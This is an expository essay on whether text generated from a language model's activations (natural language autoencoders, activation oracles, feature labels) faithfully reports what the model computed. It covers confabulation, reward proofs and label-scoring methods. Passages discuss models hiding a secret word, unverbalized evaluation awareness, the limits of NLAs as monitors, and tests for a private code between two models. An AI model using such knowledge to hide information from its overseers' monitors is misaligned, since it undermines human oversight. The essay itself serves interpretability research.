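# Do generated explanations of a language model's activations say what the model computed?

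## Activations, the text written about them, and what would make it true

Interpretability research studies what happens inside a language model between its input and its output. Some newer methods give their findings in plain English. A researcher takes part of a model's internal state, which is a list of numbers, and feeds it to a second language model, which generates a phrase or a few paragraphs about it. Researchers dispute whether this text reports what the first model was doing, because it can be fluent, sensible and even useful while some of its claims are false.

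The piece of internal state is usually an *activation*. A language model splits its input into tokens (words or parts of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. After each layer, it has one vector (an ordered list of numbers) for every token position, and each of these vectors is an activation. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) identifies each activation in a given input by its layer and token position. In Llama-3.1-8B, the model studied in that paper, each vector has about 4,000 entries. The layers mix information across positions, so the activation at the last word of a sentence can contain information about the words before it and about what is likely to come next. The model under study is the *target model*, and the input text up to the chosen position is the *source text*.

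Nobody can look at 4,000 numbers and see what they stand for. Researchers have tools to help, such as the *sparse autoencoder*, a network that splits activations into many learned features, only a few of which are active at once. But the output of these tools is also hard to interpret. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Anthropic's announcement of one of the methods described below, says that even trained researchers have to interpret it carefully. Text seems to remove that step, and it can reveal things that nobody thought to look for. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, report that early versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered an English prompt in Russian. The generated explanations kept mentioning Russian well before the prompt contained any plausible cue. This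 led the team to faulty training examples, which paired an English translation of a foreign prompt with a response still in the original language. But the team also found that explanations in its case studies contained plainly invented details about the prompts.

### Labels, answers and free descriptions

The oldest of the three kinds of generated text is the *feature label*, a short description of what makes one neuron or learned feature active across many texts. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, had GPT-4 write and then score a label for every neuron in GPT-2, a much smaller model. OpenAI called the labels "imperfect". Researchers later applied the procedure to the features of sparse autoencoders. EleutherAI, a research group, put the cost of labelling 1.5 million GPT-2 features at 1,300 dollars with an open model, against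 roughly 200,000 dollars for earlier methods. A label generalises about when a neuron or feature is active. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, interpret a label such as "years between 2000 and 2003" strictly, as the claim that the neuron is active on mentions of those years and on nothing else.

An *activation oracle* is a language model that takes activations as input alongside an ordinary question and answers the question. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues introduced the name in *Activation Oracles* (2025), building on LatentQA, a question-answering task that Pan and colleagues set up in 2024. The oracle's prompt contains a layer number, some placeholder tokens and the question. After the oracle's second layer, the method adds the target model's activations, rescaled to fit, at the placeholder positions, and the oracle then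 generates its answer. The question can be as simple as whether a film review is positive. Harder questions concern things absent from the source text. Karvonen and colleagues tried their oracle on models that had learned to hint at a secret word without stating it, and the oracle produced the right word in 21% of cases, against 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), the experimenters ask an oracle whether the model believes it is in evaluation or in deployment. They present the two options in both orders, since an oracle may favour whichever comes last. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who trained their own oracles, found that rephrasing a question moved scores by about 10% in either direction.

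The newest kind is the free *activation explanation*, which is generated without a question. Earlier methods inserted an activation into the prompt of a model that had not been trained for this task and let it continue the text. In May 2026 Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced the *natural language autoencoder*, or NLA, in which one model (the *verbalizer*) turns an activation into text and another (the *reconstructor*) turns the text back into an activation. The two are trained together to recover the original activation. The text consists of four or five snippets. The last one tends to concern the final token and what must follow it, a pattern that comes from the summaries on which the verbalizer was first trained. One of these summaries describes a passage of Korean history that breaks off in the middle of the word "Joseon", and it ends with a statement that the dynasty's name must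 be completed first. A single explanation thus mixes statements about the text with statements about the model's next step.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues argue that unprompted text deserves more weight than an oracle's answer. An oracle asked whether a user is Russian can produce a likely answer without using the activation, whereas the NLA that kept mentioning Russian had no such cue. This is a fair point about leading questions, but an NLA can still make other errors because its verbalizer is also a full language model and can fill gaps by guessing.

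### Faithfulness, and what passes for it

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish plausibility from faithfulness, and much of the later literature relies on this distinction. *Plausibility* is how convincing an explanation is to people, while *faithfulness* is how accurately it reflects the reasoning behind the model's output. They warn of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's real grounds. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome here, since the judge will rely on it.

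Fluency is a weaker requirement than either. It is how well the text is written, and a reader can judge it without knowing anything about the model. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, notes that an explanation can be fluent, coherent and persuasive and still miss the intermediate computations that influenced the output. Researchers cannot observe those computations directly, so they assess faithfulness through proxies, which rest on different assumptions and can disagree.

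An explanation can be useful without being true, so measuring its usefulness doesn't test its truth. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate this with a thought experiment in which a system explains a model's answers by highlighting words in the input. The system highlights random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users trust the answers that come with sensible-looking highlights and do better at their task, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model arrived at its answers.

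Something less extreme happens with real activation explanations, which became more useful in two studies without becoming more accurate. Chen (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, finds that under the standard NLA recipe the text becomes more useful for predicting the target model's behaviour, but unsupported details and writing defects increase. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also saw the writing get worse as training went on, though the rate of false claims in their models stayed roughly flat.

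A definition of faithfulness for text about activations must also settle whether the text has to describe a state's role in producing the output, and recent papers differ on this. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) calls an explanation faithful when it correctly describes that role. Its example is an explanation saying that a state fires on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the state is the model deciding to soften bad news. The first clause identifies the state, and the second describes its role, which is what the definition tests. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) judges each claim separately, by whether it is true of the activation and whether the reconstruction depends on it, and explicitly leaves aside what the model goes on to compute. Under that definition, an accurate clause about "sorry" could count as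 faithful without settling whether the model is deciding to soften bad news.

It seems best to define faithfulness broadly, as whether an explanation reflects what the target model represented or computed, and then to ask which of the two each claim concerns. Judging each claim separately also fits Jacovi and Goldberg's view that a strictly faithful explanation will probably never exist, and that researchers should ask how faithful a method is, and on which inputs.

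### An invented example: the museum reopening

Suppose that a target model reads the following news item, invented for illustration:

> The Ellerby Museum reopened on Saturday after a three-year renovation. Its director greeted the first visitors at the door.

A researcher takes the activation at the final full stop, and a verbalizer generates this explanation, also invented and much shorter than a real one:

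> The text is a news report on a museum reopening after building work. It names the Thornby Museum. The model predicts a quotation from the director next.

The museum's name is the easiest part to check, because anyone can read the source text, where the name is Ellerby. The explanation's claim about the name is a *confabulation*, a specific claim that is false or has no support. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe a similar real case, in which explanations of a text about a historical dynasty mention a particular king who does not appear in the text. Anthropic calls such errors easy to catch, which is right for claims about the source text.

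However, reading the source does not show where "Thornby" came from. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, point out that a description can draw on the input, the target model's knowledge, or the knowledge of the verbalizer that writes it. Perhaps the activation encoded only that some museum had reopened, and the verbalizer supplied a plausible name.

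The theme, a museum reopening, correctly describes the text, but a researcher who has the text learns nothing from that. It would be informative to learn that this activation, at this layer and this full stop, carries the theme, which is a claim about the activation rather than the text. An activation can lack information that is in its source text, and it can also hold information that the text lacks. Dingeto fitted probes, simple linear decoders, to activations of the open model Qwen-2.5-7B and found that they recovered specific facts from the text about a third as well as its general gist (roughly 6% against 18%, after correcting for chance). The name Ellerby might therefore be in the source text and missing from the activation. Conversely, the activations of the models with a secret word held something that their source text lacked. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues call information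 *privileged* when it can be obtained by inspecting the model's internal states but not by prompting the model.

To check whether the activation encodes the theme, a researcher could fit a probe on activations from many news items to tell those about museums from the rest, then apply it to the activation in question. The researcher could also check which sparse autoencoder features are active there. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found strong agreement between such features and their explanations, though features tend to capture broad concepts and the explanations are more specific. A museum feature could therefore support the theme without being evidence for "Thornby". If the invented explanation had left out the museum's name, that would prove little, because the activation might still have contained it. In one of Dingeto's synthetic tests, probes could decode certain details 55–72% of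 the time, but the verbalizer's output gave them correctly only 15–26% of the time.

The remaining claim concerns the quotation from the director. The source text stops before the quotation would appear, so it can't confirm or refute the claim. If the published article did continue with a quotation, that would show only that the verbalizer made a good guess about how newspapers write. Sampling continuations from the target model is a better test, because a model that never produces a quotation here is very unlikely to be predicting one. But even frequent quotations would not show that this activation has anything to do with them. A verbalizer that picked up only "news report" and "museum" could have inferred the rest, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that theirs may infer things the activation does not encode.

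A probe also would not show whether a model computed what an explanation describes, because a model can encode information without using it. Huang and colleagues tested whether a model uses the information described by neuron labels that GPT-4 had scored highly. They replaced a neuron's value with the one it takes on a different input and checked whether the output changed as it should if the label were right. They found little or no causal effect.

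Checking a claim about what the model does with an activation therefore requires this sort of intervention. One of the procedures that Li, Guo and colleagues use as ground truth is *activation patching*. The researcher runs the model on "Paris is the capital of", replaces one activation with its counterpart from "Rome is the capital of", and sees whether the answer changes. In the museum example, one could substitute the activation from a similar item that the model tends to continue with opening hours. With an NLA, one can also edit the explanation, replacing "a quotation from the director" with "a list of opening hours", convert both versions into activations with the reconstructor, and add the difference to the target model's activation at the full stop. If the continuations shift from quotations to opening hours, the activation has some influence on what comes next.

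Even then, the result would not be enough to justify the verb "expects". Šekrst and Geld raise this objection to a published experiment of the same design, arguing that a belief, a representation of the instructions and a mere disposition towards some output would all respond to the intervention in the same way. In the museum's case, "expects a quotation" might mean only that the model assigns a higher probability to a quotation mark as the next token.

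## What the training objective rewards

An NLA's training scores each of the verbalizer's explanations by how well a second model can reconstruct the activation from it. Nobody checks the explanation's claims during training. Whether a good score is evidence that those claims are true depends on which errors the scoring can detect.

### From activation to text and back

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first run the target model on a large body of text and save its activations at one layer. For the three Claude models they evaluated, this layer was two-thirds of the way through the network. They rescale every activation to length 1, so that only its direction matters.

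The verbalizer is a complete copy of the target model. A language model normally starts by looking up a vector, called an *embedding*, for each token in its prompt. The verbalizer's fixed prompt casts the model as "a meticulous AI researcher", asks for a description of a vector in four or five snippets of text, and contains one placeholder token. The method replaces the placeholder's embedding with the activation, multiplied by a constant. This constant is large in the open models. The researchers suspect that a large vector passes through the verbalizer's early layers almost intact, until it reaches layers whose weights can use it. The verbalizer then generates its snippets token by token.

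The reconstructor is another copy of the target model, cut off after the layer that produced the activation. Its prompt presents the explanation as a text to be summarised. A learned affine map (multiplication by a matrix, then addition of a fixed vector) converts the reconstructor's activation at the last token of this prompt into an estimate of the original activation. Šekrst and Geld explain that the map is included because a model's activation after reading a description lies in a different region from its activation while reading the original text.

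If *h* is the original activation and *ĥ* is the reconstructor's estimate, the loss is the squared distance between them, averaged over many activations and over the explanations that the verbalizer samples for them:

loss = average of ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²

The team reports this as the fraction of variance explained, or FVE, where *h̄* is the mean activation:

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²) / (average of ‖*h* − *h̄*‖²)

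A system that ignored the explanation and always returned the mean activation would have an FVE of 0. Perfect recovery would give 1.

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, in which each training step moves its estimates a little closer to the original activations. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning instead, because its parameters affect the loss only through the text it samples. Its reward is the negative of the reconstruction error. For the open models, the team used an algorithm called GRPO, which samples several explanations of the same activation and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. Suppose one explanation of the museum activation includes the name "Thornby" and another gives no name. The algorithm favours whichever leads to the better estimate. Neither model has access to the news item, so neither can check the name.

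FVE is about 0.3 to 0.4 when reinforcement learning begins, after a preparatory stage described below. It then grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of training steps and reaches 0.6 to 0.8. For the open model Gemma-3-27B, the rise from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half on 16 high-end GPUs. *nla-qwen2.5-7b-L20-av*, the model card of an NLA that the team released for Qwen2.5-7B, gives an FVE of 0.752 on the kind of text used in training. For vectors of length 1, an FVE of 0.75 means that the average cosine similarity between original and estimate is at least 0.875, where 1 means identical directions. That is a good reconstruction from a few paragraphs of text, but FVE only compares two vectors, so the truth of a sentence in the text affects it only by changing the estimate.

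### Where the English comes from

The loss does not require the text to be readable. In the team's early experiments without the preparatory stage, some runs degenerated into garbled text while FVE kept rising. The finished NLAs produce readable text because of that stage and a penalty applied during reinforcement learning.

In the preparatory stage, the team cut passages of text at random points and saved the activation at each cut. Claude Opus 4.5 then summarized each passage up to the cut. The verbalizer learned to generate the summary from the activation, and the reconstructor learned the reverse. Without this stage, the verbalizer produced nonsense because it had never received an activation in place of an embedding.

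Claude had the passage but not the activation. The researchers told it that a language model needed to predict what came next, and asked for the four or five features that would matter most for the prediction, with a focus on what the model "must be 'thinking about'" at that point. They said Claude could include examples from the text and use words such as "often" and "typically" where the model would be uncertain. They acknowledge that this prompt "deliberately leads the witness", but they wanted text that resembled an account of a model's internal processing, so that the verbalizer would begin close to its eventual task. They also accept that the summaries introduce unknown biases. To limit these, they used mostly ordinary text instead of chat transcripts, since ordinary text gives Claude no assistant character to speculate about, but they didn't study this carefully.

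Activation explanations therefore acquired much of their resemblance to reports from inside the model before reconstruction influenced them. Their hedged predictions and remarks about what must follow come from a writer that had read the passage and was imagining a reader. After this stage alone, a verbalizer could generate "The model predicts a quotation from the director next" whether or not the target model was predicting one.

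The summaries may also encourage the verbalizer to invent details. Claude could quote names correctly in the summaries because it had the passage, but the verbalizer has only the activation, which may not contain the name. If the verbalizer has learned to imitate summaries full of names, it will probably supply one anyway.

Reinforcement learning could still pull the text away from English, so the team added a penalty based on the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. The penalty compares the verbalizer's next-token probabilities with the ones it had just after the preparatory stage, and it lowers the reward as they drift apart. At the end of training, the verbalizer still writes short paragraphs under bold headings, as in the summaries. Šekrst and Geld point out that the output is fluent by design, so its fluency is not evidence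 of its accuracy. Its tone is not evidence either, since a word like "typically" may be only a habit of phrasing that the verbalizer picked up from Claude.

Even with the penalty, explanations with the same reconstruction score can differ considerably in writing quality. The team's reward includes a logarithm, originally meant to reduce the influence of a few extreme errors. In informal experiments, training was slower without the logarithm, but the explanations were substantially better written and more coherent at the same fraction of variance explained (FVE).

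Readable text could also hide a private code if the reconstructor relied on word order or odd phrasing that means nothing to a person. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by paraphrasing explanations, shuffling their parts and translating them into French. FVE fell only slightly each time, which suggests that the reconstructor mostly uses the ordinary meaning of the words. This counts in favour of NLAs because it means that the ordinary meaning of an explanation carries information about the activation. A reader who learns from an explanation that the text concerns a museum learns something that the reconstructor also uses.

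### Identifying an activation and describing it

Šekrst and Geld's central argument is that a text can carry enough information to pick out an activation and still describe it wrongly. They say that reconstruction tests whether an explanation is *sufficient* and leaves open whether it is faithful. In their explanation of the state that fires on words like "sorry", the list of words may be all the reconstructor needs. If so, deleting the claim that the model is deciding to soften bad news doesn't change the score. Replacing it with a false claim, that the model is estimating the reader's social class, changes the score only as far as the new wording changes the reconstructed activation. A false claim therefore scores as well as a true one if its wording leads the reconstructor to the same region of activation space.

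Šekrst and Geld's other example starts from an earlier experiment on Claude Haiku 3.5. When the model was asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, an internal feature for Texas became active before it answered "Austin". When the experimenters replaced this feature with one for California, the answer changed to "Sacramento". The descriptions "the state where Dallas is" and "the Lone Star State" both refer to Texas, but only the first shows how the model got from the question to the answer. A reconstructor that recovered only Texas would give them the same score. Šekrst and Geld present this as an idealisation. A real activation contains much more than Texas, and the two phrases would not reconstruct it identically.

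They overstate the point when they conclude that the score is "completely insensitive" to the part of an explanation that describes what a state does. In a footnote they concede that descriptive words can change the reconstruction and earn reward. If a verbalizer tends to write "deciding to soften bad news" for activations that share a certain direction, the reconstructor will learn to associate the phrase with that direction, and the phrase will earn reward. The score would be the same even if the direction did not make the target model soften bad news, because the phrase only has to identify the direction.

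An experiment with a closely related method shows that a text can identify an activation well and still get details wrong. In *Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracles*, Chalnev (2026) trained one model to turn activations from the middle layer of Qwen3-8B into text of up to 128 tokens, and another to turn the text back into activations. The reward was the cosine similarity between the original and reconstructed activations, which reached around 0.8. Chalnev then generated descriptions of 1,000 activations, converted each description back into a vector, and looked for the nearest of the 1,000 originals. The correct original was the nearest 95.7% of the time and among the nearest five 99.1% of the time.

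The retrieval result is weaker evidence for the descriptions than it sounds, because picking out one item from 1,000 takes only about 10 bits of information (log₂ 1,000 ≈ 9.97). A description of 128 tokens can hold far more than that, so most of it could be wrong without spoiling the match. In one of Chalnev's examples, the text is a word problem in which Alice gives apples to Bob, and the description has Sarah giving away marbles. The name and the objects are wrong, but a female character giving counted objects to someone may be enough to tell this activation from 999 others. Chalnev also concludes that the retrieval result mostly confirms that the cycle works, not that the descriptions are good.

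The descriptions also left out information that the activations contained. Chalnev gave the target model arithmetic problems such as "4 * 7 =" and took the activation just before the answer. When the answer had two digits, the description never contained it, and contained the right first digit about half the time. A linear probe on the same activations recovered the first digit every time. The descriptions mostly offered numbers like 5, 10, 12 and 15, whatever the problem.

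Chalnev's setup differs from the NLA recipe in its training data, its length limit and how it inserts activations. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested a released NLA for the same weakness. Denamganaï observes that the training loss compares an estimate with one target activation and never with alternatives, so an explanation doesn't have to rule anything out. But a person using an NLA to monitor a model has to tell a true account of an activation from a similar false one.

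Denamganaï used the NLA's own reconstructor as a stand-in for this person. It converted two competing accounts into vectors, and the test picked the account whose vector was closer to the real activation. The test picked the correct explanation in all 320 comparisons with explanations taken from other conversations. It picked the correct explanation only 60.2% of the time when the rival differed from it in one false claim, where guessing would give 50%. With only 35 cases and a standard error of 6.7 points, this second result is compatible with both chance and a modest ability to tell the accounts apart. The test also treats the verbalizer's original explanation as the true account, although such explanations often contain false claims, so some comparisons may have been between two false accounts. The gap between the two scores is still large, as one would expect if training rewards only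 identification.

### When true information earns no reward

In the examples so far, false or missing details reduce the reward only slightly. True information can also go unrewarded, even with the best possible reconstructor. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) give a short proof of this in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*.

Suppose that the reconstructor receives a text *z*. Several activations could have led the verbalizer to write this text, some more probably than others. Let *μ* be their average, weighted by probability. The reconstructor must answer with a single vector *u*, and both *u* and the activation *h* have length 1. Expanding the squared distance gives

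‖*h* − *u*‖² = ‖*h*‖² + ‖*u*‖² − 2*u*·*h* = 2 − 2*u*·*h*

Averaged over the activations compatible with the text, this becomes 2 − 2*u*·*μ*. The reconstructor does best by choosing the *u* that points in the same direction as *μ*, which makes *u*·*μ* equal to the length of *μ*. The best expected loss is therefore

2 − 2‖*μ*‖

The best possible loss depends only on *μ*, the average of the activations that fit the text. If the text fits a single activation, *μ* has length 1 and the loss is 0. If it fits several activations that point in very different directions, they partly cancel, so *μ* is short and the loss is high. Two texts with the same *μ* get the same best loss, even if one narrows down the possible activations much further.

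Lek and colleagues illustrate this with four equally likely activations in a plane, pointing right (1, 0), left (−1, 0), up (0, 1) and down (0, −1). Without any text, their average is (0, 0), so the best expected loss is 2. Suppose the activation points right and the text correctly says it is horizontal. This gives one bit of information, because it excludes up and down. But right and left also average to (0, 0), so the best expected loss is still 2 and the text earns no reward. For example, if the reconstructor outputs "right", its squared error is 0 when the activation points right and 4 when it points left, an average of 2. If it outputs "up", the squared error is 2 in both cases.

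The objective would have rewarded a different bit of information well. If the text stated that the activation pointed right or up, the remaining candidates would average to (½, ½), which has length about 0.71, and the best expected loss would drop to about 0.59. The two texts are equally true and informative, but "right or up" gives a lower loss because the candidates it leaves lie close together.

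False text can achieve a lower loss than true text. In the same example, a verbalizer could write "up" for activations pointing right or up, and "down" for those pointing left or down. Half of its statements would be false, but the reconstructor would learn from the pairs of text and activation that "up" means "right or up", and the expected loss would again be about 0.59. A verbalizer that truthfully writes "horizontal" or "vertical" has an expected loss of 2. Naming the exact direction would be true and give a loss of 0, so the problem arises only when the verbalizer cannot or does not convey everything. Every NLA described here leaves something out, since its FVE is 0.6 to 0.8.

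The example is artificial in two respects. A real verbalizer starts out using words in their English sense, and the penalty keeps it near that usage, so it can't give "up" an arbitrary meaning. And in a space with thousands of dimensions, the activations that fit a text will seldom cancel exactly. The proof shows that true information can go unrewarded, but not how often this happens in practice. It also assumes an ideal reconstructor and a fixed verbalizer. Partial cancellation, however, doesn't require an artificial example. It occurs whenever the activations compatible with a true statement form two or more clusters that lie far apart, and the statement then receives less reward than its information content would suggest. Lek and colleagues explain this statistically. The reward amounts to the log-likelihood of the activation under a model in which all activations compatible with a text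 cluster around one direction. Flow-NLA, their alternative training method, drops that assumption.

### The cost of a false claim

One might expect reinforcement learning on reconstruction to weed out false claims over time, even though the loss doesn't measure whether claims are true. Explanations are limited in length, to under 500 tokens for the Claude NLAs, so a false claim takes up space that a true and useful one could have filled. The reconstructor can also learn to ignore claims that carry no information about the activation, so inventing them doesn't improve the reconstruction. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues likewise say that claims that don't reflect the activation should, in theory, contribute little to the reconstruction.

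A verbalizer could reconstruct an activation very well by repeating the source text word for word, and the explanations do sometimes quote whole sentences. A copy would be accurate but wouldn't explain anything about the model's processing. The Claude NLAs can't copy the source texts completely because the texts are longer than the explanations, and the Claude NLA team suggests that this limit may make describing the model's internal processing work better than quoting. That is possible, but it depends on how much of the source text an activation reflects. Chalnev's descriptions mostly reflected the words just before the activation, though at full stops they were closer to a summary. If that is typical, a verbalizer could do well by guessing the last sentence or two, which would easily fit within 500 tokens.

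The reply is most convincing for claims unrelated to the text. If an explanation of the museum activation mentioned a football match, the reconstructor's estimate would probably move in the wrong direction, and the explanation would lose reward. The reply is much less convincing for near misses. "Sarah gives away marbles" is false about Alice and her apples, but it still usefully conveys that a woman is giving away countable things. "A woman gives away some objects" would convey the same and be true, but the loss doesn't favor this cautious version and may favor the concrete one. As Chalnev notes, the model that rebuilds the activation is an adapted copy of the target model, so the text works best when it puts that copy into a state similar to the original. A specific story about marbles may do this better than an abstract summary.

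The same applies to the museum's name. If the activation contains only that some museum has reopened, "Thornby Museum" and "a museum" may lead to nearly the same estimate, and the model writing the explanation may choose the name out of a habit it learned from Claude's summaries. The reply succeeds only if the invented name makes the reconstruction measurably worse or displaces something that would have made it better. In that case, the share of false claims should fall as FVE rises.

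## Checks of format and fluency, and scores for feature labels

Training does not check whether an explanation's claims are true, so researchers have to check the text afterwards. The easiest checks cover only its format and fluency. Feature labels can be tested more strictly, because a label can be used to predict whether new text will activate the feature, and a program can score many such predictions. Even so, some labels have scored high while missing half of the inputs that activated their neuron.

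### What a check of form can detect

A *structural screen* is an automatic test of form. A program might check that an NLA explanation has the required tags, has four or five parts, stays under 500 tokens, is in English and doesn't repeat any phrase over and over. The program doesn't need the source text or the activation.

A screen for the much shorter museum explanation might require three sentences, fewer than 50 words, English throughout and no repeated sentence. The version that names the Thornby Museum passes. Correcting the name to Ellerby doesn't change the result on any item, because both versions have three sentences and 27 words.

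Screens can find useless explanations, such as those that are empty, cut off or stuck in a loop, and a program can check a million explanations for these failures with very little compute. In the early NLA runs without the preparatory stage, the text degenerated while FVE kept rising, so a screen would have caught a failure that the reconstruction score missed. But even if 99% of explanations passed, every one could still contain a false claim. A screen can also reject true text, since a language check would fail a French translation of an accurate explanation.

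A fluency check is a little more thorough, since a person or a language model has to read the explanation and judge the writing. But changing "Thornby" to "Ellerby" would not affect that judgment either.

In the NLA training runs mentioned earlier, including those in which Lek and colleagues counted writing defects, the text became more useful as the writing got worse. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured the improvement with five evaluations where they could anticipate what information an activation should contain, and scores rose during training for all three Claude models. Some gains were small, such as the Opus 4.6 NLA's rise from 83% to 86% on a classification task. Still, anyone choosing among versions of these NLAs by fluency would have picked the early ones, which were less informative and no more truthful.

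In one of the team's examples, the prompt asks Claude Opus 4.6 for a rhyming couplet that opens with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The explanation of the activation at the end of that line repeatedly mentions a rabbit, and the model then finished the couplet with "a starving rabbit". But the explanation is poorly written. One line of verse it invents reads "He picked up the carrot, it's what he'd eat it". It also quotes a request for help with rhymes that appears nowhere in the prompt. A fluency check would penalize the broken grammar but miss the invented request, which is grammatical.

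### Tests for a hidden code

Prose that gets worse as reconstruction improves could mean that the verbalizer and the reconstructor are developing a private code. But in the tests described earlier, paraphrasing, shuffling and translating the explanations reduced FVE only slightly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues add that these losses did not grow during training, though they should have if the models were developing such a code.

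These results are good evidence against a code in the phrasing, but they don't show whether the explanations are true. A careful French translation of the museum explanation still contains a *musée Thornby*. Proper names usually survive paraphrasing, reordering and translation, so the tests would also miss a code made of names. Suppose the verbalizer tended to write "Thornby" whenever an activation reflected a small English town, and the reconstructor had learned this pattern. The name would improve the reconstruction despite being false, and all three tests would leave it in place.

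Two other transformations lowered FVE much more. One rewrote explanations to make them coherent, which meant removing contradictory claims, and the other compressed them into two or three sentences. These drops may have grown late in training. The team does not treat them as clear evidence of a code, because both transformations remove information as well as wording. That seems right, but the results also suggest that some of the material removed for coherence had been helping the reconstructor, even though at least one of any two contradictory claims must be false.

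### How researchers score feature labels

A feature label is easier to test than an activation explanation in one respect, because it applies to any text the model might read. To test the label "years between 2000 and 2003", a researcher can collect new text, hide the activations and measure how well they can be predicted from the label. An explanation of the activation at one particular full stop can't be tested this way, because it applies only to that activation.

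Bills and colleagues used *simulation scoring* for their GPT-2 labels in 2023. GPT-4 reads a label and an excerpt and predicts, for every token, how active the neuron is. The score is the correlation between the real activations *a* and the predicted ones *â*, taken over all tokens of all excerpts together:

score = covariance(*a*, *â*) / (standard deviation of *a* × standard deviation of *â*)

A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall in exact proportion to the real activations, and 0 means the two have no linear relation. Each score uses ten excerpts, five containing the neuron's strongest activations and five chosen at random.

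Simulation is expensive because the model has to produce a number for every token. In July 2024, EleutherAI estimated that simulation cost $4,700 per million features with a small commercial model, compared with $125 for either of two simpler methods, detection and fuzzing.

In *detection*, a model reads the label and a few whole passages and picks out the ones where the feature is active. EleutherAI drew five activating passages from each tenth of the feature's activation distribution, so that the test covered weak activations as well as strong ones. It also added twenty random passages where the feature was inactive.

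In *fuzzing*, each passage has marks around some of its tokens, and the model judges whether the marks are in the right places. EleutherAI took seven activating passages from each tenth of the distribution. It marked the active tokens in five of them, and in the other two it marked a similar number of tokens on which the feature was inactive. The result for either method is the *balanced accuracy*:

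balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of positive items answered "yes" + share of negative items answered "no")

A scorer that always answers "yes" gets 0.5, however many positive items the test contains.

A label can be too broad or too narrow, and these tests are worse at catching the first error. EleutherAI gives the example of a feature that is active on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't", so the label "the word *stop*" is too broad. A simulator that predicts activity on every "stop" can still get a high correlation, because a handful of random excerpts will rarely include the word in other contexts. EleutherAI acknowledges that detection has a similar weakness when its counterexamples come from random text. Fuzzing was supposed to help, because it requires the scoring model to judge particular tokens. On inspection, however, the model mostly failed to recognise the wrongly marked passages,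 even though the marked tokens were chosen at random.

The average of the detection and fuzzing scores had a correlation of 0.61 with the simulation score. EleutherAI calls this correlation a sanity check and does not treat simulation as the truth. This is sensible because methods that all overrate broad labels would agree on a broad label whether or not it was right.

Another test has a language model write new text that fits the label, then measures whether the feature is active on that text. In *SAEExplainer*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested two labels for the same feature of Gemma-2-9B this way. The first, from Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features, was "coding syntax and elements related to web development or programming instructions". It is fluent and sounds reasonable, but the sentence the model wrote to fit it was about HTML, and the feature's activation was 0.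 A more specific label, about the Dart programming language and some of its libraries, led to a sentence with an activation of 135.54. The main problem with the Neuronpedia label is that it is too broad, since Dart is a programming language, but a reader who relied on it would expect the feature to be active on text where it isn't.

Neuronpedia's default labels for two layers of Gemma-2-9B also did poorly. They scored only 21% and 28% on a measure of how reliably text written from a label activates the feature. Labels by GPT-5 scored 39% and 49%. However, this test favors labels that are too narrow, which is the opposite of simulation's bias. The label "the word *stop* after *don't*" would pass easily even if the feature also activated on *stop* after *won't*.

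### Labels that scored well and failed

Huang and colleagues checked whether the labels with the highest simulation scores were as accurate as those scores suggested. Bills and colleagues had treated a score above 0.8 as a sign that, according to GPT-4, a label accounted for most of a neuron's behaviour at its strongest activations. About 1,700 labels, roughly 0.6% of the total, scored above 0.8, and Huang and colleagues sampled 300 of them.

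The researchers built two sets of sentences for each label. For the first, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that the label covered and put each into a sentence. This set shows how often the neuron is active where the label implies it should be. For the second, the researchers searched a large corpus for text on which the neuron was active, and GPT-3.5 judged whether the label covered it. The researchers checked the sentences by hand, found over 95% valid, and discarded those that were wrong or ambiguous.

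The neurons were active on 64% of the strings that their labels covered (the precision), and the labels covered 50% of the strings that activated the neurons (the recall). One neuron labeled "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday" in a sentence about an evening music class, but not on "Thursday" in a sentence about groceries. It was also active in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence. The labels still contained information, since their F1 score, which combines precision and recall, averaged 0.56, while randomly assigned labels scored 0.00. Within the sample, the simulation score did not help distinguish better labels from worse ones, as its correlation with F1 was −0.1. However, all 300 labels had simulation scores between 0.8 and 1, and a range that narrow leaves little room for a correlation to appear.

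A short calculation in the same paper shows how a poor label can earn a perfect simulation score. Suppose that a neuron is active only on "2000" and the label is "years 2000 and 2001". Half of the label is wrong. To expose the error, an excerpt has to contain "2001", and such an excerpt can only be among the five random ones, since the other five contain the neuron's strongest activations. If a fraction *p* of the corpus contains "2001", the chance of at least one such excerpt is

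1 − (1 − *p*)⁵ ≈ 5*p*

If one excerpt in a thousand contains "2001", the error goes unnoticed about 99.5% of the time. Any other false addition to a label is also likely to go unnoticed if what it adds is rare. Huang and colleagues avoided this problem by generating sentences from the label, so about half of their test cases for this label would contain "2001".

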